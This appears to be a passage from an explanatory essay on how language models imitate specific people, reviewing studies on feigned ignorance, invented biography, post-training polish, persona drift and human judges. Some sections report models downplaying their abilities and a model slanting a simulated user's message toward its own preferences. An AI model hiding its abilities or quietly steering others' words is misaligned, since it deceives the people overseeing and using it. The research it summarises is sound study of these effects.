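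Such models also write less convincingly. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer as people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930 would have. Models trained only on historical text were the best at recognising authentic answers as probable, but commercial models wrote better answers. A cutoff date also applies equally to every character. It would stop an imitation of a Victorian gardener from mentioning television, but not from drawing on everything that other Victorians had written about orchids.

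### When can a model play ignorant?

The best evidence that models can hide their abilities comes from simulations of young children. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six in conversation with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Most children answer correctly from about age four. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't take into account that Maxi didn't see the move.

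Older simulated children were generally right more often and used more complex language. One simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!" The models evidently don't use all their ability for every character they play. Milička and colleagues also describe GPT-4 playing a father who has no calculator and can't work out an exact answer.

However, GPT-4 exaggerated the toddlers' abilities. It often got the chocolate task right even when imitating a one-year-old. Its imitations were most faithful when the prompt first had it explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds develops. When the prompt contained about 100 turns of real conversation with a child and did not state the child's age, the imitated children were notably too accurate. This matters for imitations of individuals because builders usually give the model samples of someone's speech or writing but no description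 of what the person fails to understand.

Even a model that knows the theory can make mistakes when applying it. In one conversation, the simulated two-year-old correctly said that Maxi would look in the cupboard. The model had meant this answer to be wrong, and added a note explaining that the child said the cupboard because a two-year-old would get the question wrong.

These models were from 2023, and the tasks are famous, so descriptions of them had probably appeared in the training data. Psychologists have described in detail what children get wrong at each age, which gave the models a good guide to the ignorance they were supposed to show. The order of the Harry Potter books helps in a similar way, since it determines what Harry knows. Both cases suggest that a model plays ignorant best when it has a reliable description of what the character doesn't know and something makes it consult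 that description before answering. Even then, the model may stop playing ignorant after a correction or during a long conversation.

No such description exists for most people. Nobody has written a list of the bridges Margaret has never heard of, and she couldn't write a complete one herself. Someone building an imitation of her could tell the model that she knows nothing about gardening, but would also have to think of every other subject she knows nothing about. The model could also apply the instruction too broadly and deny knowing what a rose is.

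### Invented biography

Sometimes an imitation only appears to know more than the original. Margaret's imitation may correctly name the designer of a bridge in Portugal, which she couldn't have done. Asked about her first employer, it may answer just as quickly and confidently, describing a Mr. Hargreaves who smoked a pipe, but the model has made him up because it has never read anything about her first employer.

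Ahn and colleagues tested whether models playing fictional characters would claim to have seen events that the characters had missed. For example, Hermione was not there when Harry received his Invisibility Cloak, so a model playing her shouldn't say that she saw it happen. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 33 percent of these questions correctly and GPT-4o 74 percent, although the prompt warned them that an absent character would probably not know what had happened. The models had much more text about Hermione to learn from than they would have about a private person.

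Han and colleagues' check works because the facts are on record. A tester can look up the answer about the Portuguese bridge and then find out whether Margaret knew it. But the tester can check an answer about Mr. Hargreaves only by asking Margaret or someone who worked with her, which is impossible if they are all dead.

Suppose a tester asks Margaret and her imitation ten questions about foreign bridges and ten about her working life. Margaret gets four right about the bridges and nine about her life, having forgotten one colleague's name. The imitation gets nine right about the bridges and two about her life, both by luck. Margaret scores higher overall, 13 to 11. But a stranger can check only the answers about bridges, where the imitation did better, and may well trust its stories about her life because those answers were right.

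## How much of the polish comes from training models to be good assistants?

If a reader told Margaret that her column on the viaduct was rubbish, she might reply that he was an idiot, but a model imitating her would more likely thank him for his feedback and offer to clarify. Her columns contain no replies to angry readers, so this politeness must come from somewhere else, and post-training is the likely source.

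### How rewards change a model

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers to requests. Then people or other models judge the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict these judgements. The developers use the predictions as rewards and adjust the first model until its answers score well.

A common version of this training also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to:

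original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here e is about 2.718, and a larger β means a stronger penalty for change. Suppose a base model imitating Margaret answers the angry reader with an insult 50 percent of the time, a curt dismissal 30 percent of the time and a patient explanation 20 percent of the time. The patient explanation earns a reward of 2 and the others earn nothing. With a β of 1, the share of patient explanations rises to 65 percent, and with a β of 0.5 it rises to 93 percent. Post-training therefore exaggerates what raters like, even if Margaret seldom does it. Lowering the temperature would instead have favoured the insult, because a low temperature exaggerates what she usually does.

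The training also narrows the range of answers, and *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to something people write, so the model has to cover rare replies as well as common ones. Reward training mainly penalises the model for producing answers that score badly, so once it has found one kind of answer that scores well, it loses little by dropping other kinds, even if they are just as human.

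### The Assistant as a character

This explains why a model is polite when it speaks as itself, but not why it stays polite when someone asks it to be Margaret. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation they call the persona selection model. They propose that post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters a base model can play, the Assistant, and that the training examples serve as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

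The account helps explain some strange experimental results. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. On this account, it did so because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Similarly, rewarding kindness and accuracy may also produce other traits of the type of person who is kind and accurate. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a summary for general readers, points out that Anthropic trained Claude to be ethical, curious and kind. Anthropic never told Claude to like *The Godfather* or claim to live in San Francisco, but it has done both. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that the account allows for a range of possible Assistants, so the character can also vary with the conversation.

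If the account is right, a request to speak as Margaret may produce the Assistant acting as Margaret, and the Assistant is poorly suited to the part. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) similarly argues that a post-trained model told to act as a chatbot user will write what an assistant would expect a user to say.

Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant an easy probability question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped,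 it usually favoured the task that Claude prefers. The base model gave the two results about equal probability.

The coin test also poses a problem for the persona selection account. If post-training had only picked out a character, the model should still be able to write a user's message as a user would. Post-training may instead have changed how the model writes all people, including users, which would explain tidy imitations without supposing that the Assistant is acting. However, Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models mostly behave like base models when the text isn't laid out as a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting, it treated the request as a line from a programmer's file and wrote the rest of the file. They say they don't know how complete their account is, and that it may fit less well as post-training grows.

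### Which kind of model writes more like people?

Kang compared seven pairs of base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and dialogues about booking restaurants. Kang instructed the post-trained models to simulate the user, while the base models only had to continue the text.

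One of Kang's measures is perplexity, which captures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Another measure, MAUVE, compares a large set of a model's messages with a set of people's messages. It falls if the model writes things that people seldom write or misses things that they do write, and it reaches 1 if the two sets are indistinguishable. These are the results on Reddit for three of the pairs:

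| Model | Perplexity of people's messages | Perplexity of the model's own messages | Effective number of different messages out of eight | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 14.7 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 0.96 |
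| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 36.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 0.41 |

The post-trained models predicted people's messages less well than the base models did, and the messages they wrote were more alike. The drop in prediction ranged from slight for Mistral to large for Qwen. Post-training covers many different methods, and some evidently harm imitation far less than others.

In conversations about planning a trip, the post-trained models' messages also gave away too much. Each simulated user had a list of private preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the real person and a base model both answered that they were fine. A post-trained model answered that it was fine, that it was in town for the day, and that it would like recommendations for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. People's messages contained 0.9 preferences on average,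 base models' 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models' 2.8 to 6.6. Stating every preference clearly in the first message may well make a simulated user seem more coherent than a person who remembers halfway through the conversation that she has children with her.

The advantage of base models was smaller in the restaurant dialogues, where people followed a set task. Mistral's base and post-trained models both scored 0.67 on MAUVE. Kang also compared the order in which speakers made requests, gave information and said thank you. Base models were usually a little closer to people, but for one pair of models the post-trained version did as well or better. Nobody in these conversations was a named person with a known history, so the study measured how closely models write like people in general and didn't test how well they would imitate a particular person such as Margaret.

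### Where post-training helps

*SimBench* reaches a more favourable verdict on post-training. Hu and colleagues collected 20 sets of questions that people had answered, on subjects from moral dilemmas to jokes, and asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers would divide. The basic score is:

100 × (1 − the prediction's distance from people's answers ÷ an even split's distance from people's answers)

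The distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares. If people split 70–30 on a question and the model predicts 60–40, the model is 0.1 away and an even split is 0.2 away, so the model scores 50. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole set of questions, which keeps the score from blowing up when people are evenly divided.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and its post-trained version scored 19.8. Post-training raised the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 13.3 to 27.6.

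However, the benefit depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where people divide evenly among all the options. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training added as much as 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and vanished at about 0.8, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. Above that level, the base models did better.

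Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' predictions. The narrowing therefore offset about a quarter of the direct gain.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they set different tasks. In *SimBench*, the post-trained models wrote out the percentage of people who would choose each option, such as 30 percent for one and 70 for another. A model might forecast a group's answers well even if it imitates a person badly. Hu and colleagues also measured the probabilities that post-trained models gave to each option when answering, and these matched people's answers much less well. So a post-trained model can describe a disagreement that its own answers hardly show, and someone talking to an imitation sees only the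 answers. The comparison between base and post-trained models is also slightly uneven, because Hu and colleagues used only the option probabilities for base models.

### Nicer than the original

People often give questionnaire answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Models imitating people might add to this bias. On *SimBench*'s questions about Machiavellianism (the willingness to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than an even split across the options would have. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes it hard for models to express views that developers discourage. But a low score doesn't show which way a model erred, and the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people would find jokes. GPT-4.1 also did very well on a questionnaire about authoritarian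 attitudes, so a model can sometimes predict unattractive answers. The Columbia twins' greater trust in other people is clearer evidence that imitations shift toward flattering answers, though those researchers didn't isolate the cause either.

Fiction offers a more direct test, because a villain's profile says outright that he is cruel. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from books, 200 at each of four moral levels. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then listed everything that was out of character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score was:

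5 − 0.5 × (sum of the ratings) − 0.1 × (highest rating) + 0.15 × (number of the character's turns)

| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Good but flawed | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, who put themselves first without meaning any harm. This matters more for imitations of real people than the result for villains, since hardly anyone is a villain but almost everyone is selfish sometimes. Reasoning before answering didn't improve results with egoists or villains for the models that could do it.

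Some poor portrayals of villains made them cruder rather than nicer. In one scene, a scheming queen visits a paranoid king and tries to charm her way into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 instead had them shout insults and threats at each other. Yi and colleagues think that post-training discourages deceit more than it discourages plain aggression. A model imitating a sly person might therefore make them rude instead.

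Post-training is a plausible cause of all this, but Yi and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't rule out other causes. Schemers may be harder to write because they have to say one thing while wanting another. The judge was also a language model, and its scores may reflect a bias about how villains talk. Some of the detailed results don't fit the post-training explanation. For example, the average penalty was higher for loyal characters among the paragons (3.43) than for cruel ones among the villains (3.33), although nobody trains models to avoid loyalty.

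### When a model writes the profile

Tidying can also happen earlier, if a model helps to write the description of the person to be imitated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six openly available models to create about a million profiles of imaginary Americans. The simplest profiles gave only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. In the second kind, a model added facts such as income and occupation. In the third it also added views and habits, and in the fourth it wrote a free description.

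The researchers then had models answer questions as these people. The more of the profile a model had written, the further the answers drifted to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election. The votes also drifted left for 2016 and 2020, although the results of those elections were probably in the training data. As models wrote more of the profile, the imaginary people also became more likely to prefer a greener car that cost $10,000 more, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare with these last preferences, so they could not tell whether the drift made them less accurate.

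The descriptions became more cheerful as the models wrote more of them. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and words for hardship and failure were largely missing. The study didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so it can't show whether pretraining or post-training caused this. Pretraining text may contain many cheerful short biographies, since people write them for company websites and funeral programmes.

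Someone building an imitation of Margaret could run into this problem by asking a model to expand a page of notes into a fuller portrait. The model might add that she is proud of her town's heritage and loves sharing her knowledge with young engineers. If she can't stand young engineers, the imitation will be wrong about that however well it follows the portrait. Summarising real material seems much safer than inventing details, since accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when Park and colleagues replaced their interviews with bullet points.

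### Would a real person make a steadier character?

So far, post-training has made characters more uniform. There is also an argument that it makes them less steady. *The Void*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that developers had asked models to play an assistant whose personality they had barely described. A reader suggested testing whether this missing personality causes some of the models' odd inconsistencies by training a base model on one real person's writing. If it does, that model should have fewer of them, because the writing supplies a personality.

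nostalgebraist once built something similar, a bot called Frank that posted on the social network Tumblr and had learned from nostalgebraist's blog. Frank had no consistent character and contradicted earlier statements about herself from one post to the next. This seems to be evidence against the suggestion, but nostalgebraist has several reasons for not considering the bot a clean test.

The earliest versions used GPT-2, a model so weak that the bot mostly wrote nonsense, though it copied the blog's style and favourite subjects. Later versions used better models, ending with a 13-billion-parameter model from the first Llama series. By then, nostalgebraist wanted the bot to entertain people and had added so many other Tumblr blogs to the training data that the original blog was a tiny part of it. This made the bot sound like a generic Tumblr user, even when it wrote under nostalgebraist's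 name. A final round of training on the original blog alone brought back some of the voice. The bot also wrote about ten candidates for each post, and other programs chose among them, mainly by predicting how many likes and shares each would get. Choosing posts this way might also have made the bot seem less consistent.

A fair test would be to train one copy of a recent base model on a single person's writing and another to be an assistant, then ask both the same questions about themselves many times. The first copy would very likely give more consistent answers about subjects the person had often written about. On everything else, it would still have to make up an answer, as with Margaret's first employer, and the answer might change each time.

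### How much remains in base models

The smooth, forthcoming manner mostly disappears in base models. On Reddit, base models had MAUVE scores of 0.96 to 0.97 out of a perfect 1, while post-trained models scored 0.41 to 0.90. If anything, base models are slightly too messy, since their messages were less predictable than people's in all three pairs in the table.

Other kinds of polish don't need post-training. The small chess models that outplayed the people they learned from had no post-training and were only sampled at a low temperature. A base model has also learned about roses from its training data, and can give that knowledge to a character who lacks it. Post-training for truthfulness may make this worse, as Aher and colleagues suspected. MAUVE can't detect the problem, because it pools about a thousand messages by different people. A model could score well by writing what some Reddit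 user would have written, even if the user it was imitating didn't know the answer. None of these studies had a base model and its post-trained version imitate the same named person and then counted the errors, so nobody yet knows how much of an imitation's extra knowledge would remain without post-training.

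## Do readers find the imitation more convincing than the real person?

In the invented test with Margaret, eight of ten regular readers took the imitation for the real columnist. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They had a model impersonate 112 British public figures, and the public rated the imitations as more authentic than what the real people had said.

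### Politicians on television

On the BBC programme *Question Time*, a panel of politicians, journalists and other well-known people answers questions from the audience. Herbold and colleagues took 520 answers from 30 episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. For each answer, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked it to mimic the speaker in about 200 words, in a conversational tone.

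In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers for authenticity (how likely it was that the speaker had really said this), coherence (how logically the answer flowed) and relevance to the question. They knew the material came from *Question Time*, but learned only at the end that a model had written some of it.

The imitations did better on all three. To show by how much, Herbold and colleagues used a measure that ranks the pairs of answers by how far apart their ratings are and then calculates:

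(sum of ranks favouring the imitation − sum of ranks favouring the original) ÷ sum of all ranks

The result is 1 if every difference favours the imitation and 0 if the two sides balance.

| | People who saw one answer at a time | People who saw both answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.84 | 0.87 |

A score of 0.55 means that 77.5 percent of the total favoured the imitations and 22.5 percent favoured the originals. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), gave the single-answer results in standard deviations instead: 0.66 for authenticity, 1.23 for relevance and 1.25 for coherence.

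The imitations' advantage in authenticity was much smaller than the other two, and it halved when people could compare the answers directly. It was also small (0.25) among people who had read the speaker's short biography, but the originals never scored higher than the imitations.

Participants had some idea of what each speaker would say, and the imitations fitted it. Herbold and colleagues showed some participants a real answer under the name of a different, randomly chosen panellist. They rated these answers 0.39 lower for authenticity than the same answers under the right name, and 0.59 lower than the imitations. People who said they knew the speaker well gave similar ratings to everyone else, but there were too few of them for a reliable comparison.

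Participants found the imitations no more authentic when their content was similar to the speaker's real answer. They judged about a third of the imitations to be similar and about half to be different. Herbold and colleagues then read 50 of the dissimilar pairs. In 21, the speaker and the model both answered the question without taking different sides; in 16, only one of them answered it; and in 13, they took different positions. If those 50 are typical, about 13 percent of all the imitations took a position different from the speaker's. In a summary by the University of Passau, Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, calls this particularly problematic because someone could use such answers to mislead the public about a politician's views.

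### Was the comparison fair?

The model had an advantage because it was producing written text, while the panellists were speaking live on national television. Herbold and colleagues accept this as the likely reason for the panellists' lower coherence. Five participants also commented that panellists have no time to prepare. The coherence result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model reasons better than the panellists do.

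The relevance result is harder to explain by the panellists' having spoken live. In the 50 pairs of answers that the researchers read, only the model answered the question in 14, and only the panellist did in 2. Politicians often avoid questions on purpose, and they would probably do so in writing too, whereas post-training teaches a model to answer what people ask. An imitation that always answers is therefore more relevant than the politician but less like them. The model's wording may also have helped a little, since its answers often contained every significant word of the question and the panellists' answers rarely did.

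Herbold and colleagues ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations for the difference in authenticity, and checked that the real answers made sense without the rest of the discussion. Participants knew they were reading a television debate, so they had reason to expect some untidiness. The real speakers used phrases such as "I think" far more often than the model did, but participants either didn't notice or didn't treat it as a clue. Still, nobody reran the test with tidied transcripts or asked the panellists to write 200-word answers, so the untidiness of speech could explain some of the difference.

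### A philosopher against his own books

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, compared written answers by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett with answers from a language model trained on his work. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions in 40 to 122 words each, and the researchers collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for quality.

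Judges saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say. Online participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, instead rated how much each answer resembled what "a real human philosopher" might say.

| Judges | Number | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
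|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to be right at least 80 percent of the time, so 51 percent surprised them. But the experts were harder to fool than that figure suggests, because each question set Dennett's answer against four of the model's. Experts chose the average machine answer only about 12 percent of the time. If the answers kept the same relative appeal when a judge saw only two of them, an expert would choose Dennett's over a typical machine answer about 51 ÷ (51 + 12), or 81 percent, of the time. For the online participants, the same calculation gives 56 percent. So people who knew Dennett's work usually found his answers more convincing than the model's, while people who didn't could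 hardly tell them apart.

Some of the experts' success came from how the answers referred to people rather than from their philosophical content. The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 percent correct. Dennett called them Dave and Jerry, while the model generally used their surnames, as one would in a book.

### When the model beat Dennett

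On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether anybody could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Of the 25 experts, 5 picked this answer. Eleven chose a machine answer in which some robots already have beliefs, with a reference to Rodney Brooks, a robot builder whose work Dennett often mentioned. Eight chose another machine answer, although it contained a reasoning error that few people would make.

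The experts had a good reason for their mistake. In his early work, Dennett readily attributed beliefs to machines, and his short answer seemed to conflict with that. The imitation's answer fitted his books better than his own did. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think that chess computers were agents of a very limited kind, with beliefs about where the pieces are.

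The other question was about free will. Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has it, and joked that a person who lost this ability would have to be institutionalised. Eight experts picked his answer, while eleven picked a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom, starting with not being physically constrained. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with the laws of physics often make this point, and Dennett was one of the best known of them. The model had produced a typical answer for a philosopher of his type.

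In *Results*, a blog post about the experiment, Schwitzgebel (2022) finds Dennett's two answers witty and the machine answers blander. His readers disagreed with each other. One thought Dennett's answers "looked thrown together by a computer", while another recognised him by the line about the baby. A third suggested that most people know Dennett from his books and papers, where he quips less. This is probably right, and it would make the experts like Margaret's regular readers, who know how she writes a column but not how she answers a question.

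*GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports that the model did not simply copy sentences from Dennett's books, so experts who chose its answers over his were not just choosing his earlier writing over his new answers. The model's 40 answers shared only five strings of seven or more words with the training texts, and these were book titles and stock phrases.

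Shorter phrases were more revealing. The machine answers contained 124 different five-word strings from Dennett's works in 3,240 words, or about 38 per thousand, while Dennett's own answers contained 18 in 745 words, or about 24 per thousand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model may in some respects be a "supernormal" Dennett, even more inclined than he was to use his favourite phrases. This makes the imitation a mild caricature, and a reader who looks for those phrases will find them more often in the imitation.

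Dennett told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that most of the machine's answers were pretty good and that he would sign on to a few of the best "without further ado". He called a few others nonsense or obvious failures to understand his views. He worried about the technology, called GPT-3 a sort of automatic plagiarist, and asked for laws against some uses of it.

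Experts and online participants could judge the model's failures very differently. In one machine answer, consciousness was among the "great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave this an average rating of 1.20, close to the lowest possible. Online participants gave it 3.59 as something a real philosopher might say, which is higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. Their rating was reasonable, since some philosopher might well say it. But a student who put questions to the model instead of reading Dennett could conclude that Dennett had said it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn about this, and recommend caution before anyone releases such a model, even with the author's permission.

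They also stress that their experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge talks with a hidden partner to work out whether it is a machine. They assume experts who could ask follow-up questions would soon have identified this model; a current model would be much harder to identify.

### Imitating novelists

Fine-tuning matters even more in fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes blind comparisons between passages by AI and by expert human writers, both in the style of well-known authors. The judges included 28 people trained in graduate writing programmes. These readers preferred the human passages when the AI worked only from a prompt, but preferred the AI passages after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works.

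The study reports the preferences as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour the AI.

| Readers | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers with a college education | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model to the human writers on both measures, and the general readers did so by a wider margin. The trained readers thought the model captured an author's style much better, but they found its prose only somewhat better.

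According to the study's analysis, fine-tuning helped because it removed quirks that make AI writing recognizable, such as frequent clichés. If so, the trained readers had originally disliked the assistant's voice more than the imitation of the author. This fits the evidence that post-training gives characters a manner of their own, and it shows that training on one author's work can remove much of that manner.

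However, the model was compared with other imitators, not with the novelists themselves. A person with a writing degree imitating a famous novelist has read some of the novels and has to get the voice right in a few pages, while the model has trained on all the novels. The result shows that fine-tuned models are very good at pastiche, but not that readers would prefer a new page by the model to one by the novelist, as when more experts chose a model's answer about robots than chose Dennett's own.

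*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers and describes how writers reacted to learning that they had preferred the machine's writing. Many decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it, and no longer mainly in the quality of the result. That view may be sensible, but it is not the standard they had used when judging the passages blind.

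### Judges who know the person

Friends know things about a person that were never written down, which should make them much harder to fool. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the imitation of their lead author that they had built from his messages. They recruited 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. In text chats of up to ten minutes, the players discussed how to handle an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper. One friend acted as the judge and had to decide which of two players was the author. None of the friends knew that an AI would be playing.

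In ten rounds the author was absent, and the judge was really choosing between the AI system and a friend pretending to be him. The judges chose the system seven times. In another twenty rounds the system played against the author himself, and the judges correctly chose him thirteen times.

Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. To rule out chance by the usual standard, the system would have had to win nine of the ten rounds against friends, or the author fifteen of the twenty against the system. The results fit an imitation that friends can barely tell from the original, but also one that they would catch four times in five.

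The rules also made judging harder. Shared memories, such as a birthday present, are the best evidence a friend has, but a judge who asked about them risked disqualification. The author was at a disadvantage too, because he played two games at once, answering each in turn, while each game had its own copy of the system. The distraction may well have made him sound less like himself.

The friends' comments afterwards are more informative than the scores. Many found the imitation exaggerated. It used too many emojis, repeated the same opening, and said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas the author tends to save it for the end. It was also too agreeable. One judge called the other players incompetent and became suspicious when one of them didn't object, because the author "would've pushed back". Another noticed a message that replied to everything at once, like a closing summary.

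Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their prompt may have caused some of this, since they instructed the model to stay on topic. But they also instructed it not to repeat itself, and it repeated itself anyway. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a newer one might follow such instructions better.

One judge recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same remark but did not connect it to the party. In another game, the system mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum. This made a friend wonder whether the author had ever been to New York, which a stranger would have had no reason to question.

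### The same replies, judged by strangers and by friends

The clearest evidence that the preference depends on who is judging comes from the test by Guo and colleagues. Five strangers preferred one of the imitations to the volunteer's real replies, while seven friends ranked the real replies first. The test used 60 questions, half small talk and half about opinions.

The imitation that the strangers found most convincing used the volunteer's stored messages as a memory, but the researchers had not fine-tuned its model, so it still wrote much as an assistant does. The friends found the imitations without fine-tuning, including this kind, the least convincing.

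For example, when asked whether they preferred big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The answer from the imitation that strangers liked also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town. The friends ranked this balanced, considerate answer below those of all the other imitations. They preferred a fine-tuned version's answer, which was that small cities were too slow and it couldn't live like that.

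The study had only twelve judges and one volunteer. Its statistical tests treat each judgement as independent, although the same few people made all of them, so the preferences are probably less certain than the tests suggest. The model was also small, and a better one might have fooled the friends more often. In *IMPersona*, by Wellyanto and colleagues, the judges also knew the person, and an imitation with fine-tuning and a structured memory reached a success rate of 44.4 percent.

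### Why smooth writing seems genuine

In psychology experiments, people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read or when they have encountered it before, even if neither has any bearing on whether it is true. The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they understood something but not why it was easy, so they attribute the ease to the statement being true or familiar. A similar mistake could make an imitation seem authentic. If a model imitating a well-known politician gives a clearly written answer, a reader may feel that it is just what the politician would say, only because it is easy to read.

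None of the studies of imitations tested this explanation directly, but some of the evidence fits it. *Question Time* viewers would normally recognise a politician by party and manner, and a clearly written answer that states the expected position is easy to match to both. Dennett's jokes take a moment to work out, and one reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post thought the line about the baby looked like a computer glitch, while another took the joke about institutionalising people for GPT-3 drifting off the subject. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by an AI. Readers rated the AI text higher in three pairs, the human text higher in one, and saw no difference in the other six. In the three pairs where the AI text was rated higher, the person had written informally, with typos and incomplete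 sentences. The readers were rating quality, though, and someone can think a text is well written without believing that a particular person wrote it.

Smoothness can also make readers doubt an imitation. Seven participants in the *Question Time* study wrote that the answers were so coherent that they began to suspect an AI, and the author's friends were suspicious of the tidy summary. Smoothness is probably most convincing to people who have no better evidence to judge by. To a judge who knows that the author always argues back, a smooth and friendly reply is evidence that someone else wrote it.

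### What the judges have to go on

Judges compare an answer with their own idea of the person, which they get from different sources. The online participants in the Dennett study had only a general notion of how philosophers talk. Most *Question Time* viewers probably know a minister's party and a few public positions, which are also in the Wikipedia paragraph given to the model. The experts on Dennett knew his books, and the model was trained on the same books. In each case the model had been trained on or given much of what the judge knew, so its answers could match the judge's expectations, sometimes better than the real person's did.

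This would explain why more reading helped the Dennett experts so little. Sixty-eight percent of them had read over a thousand pages of his work, compared with 18 percent of the blog readers, yet the experts picked his answer only slightly more often. Another thousand pages would mostly have taught them things the model had also learned. The first names helped because they came from Dennett's friendships, not his prose.

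Friends remember the bachelor party, the arguments and the years of ordinary conversation. Guo and colleagues and Wellyanto and colleagues used archives that contained some of this, but their systems often failed to draw on it. A better system might use the archive well enough to convince friends too. It would still have to convince people who remember things nobody typed, such as Margaret's brother, who has heard her change her mind over dinner about the footbridge.

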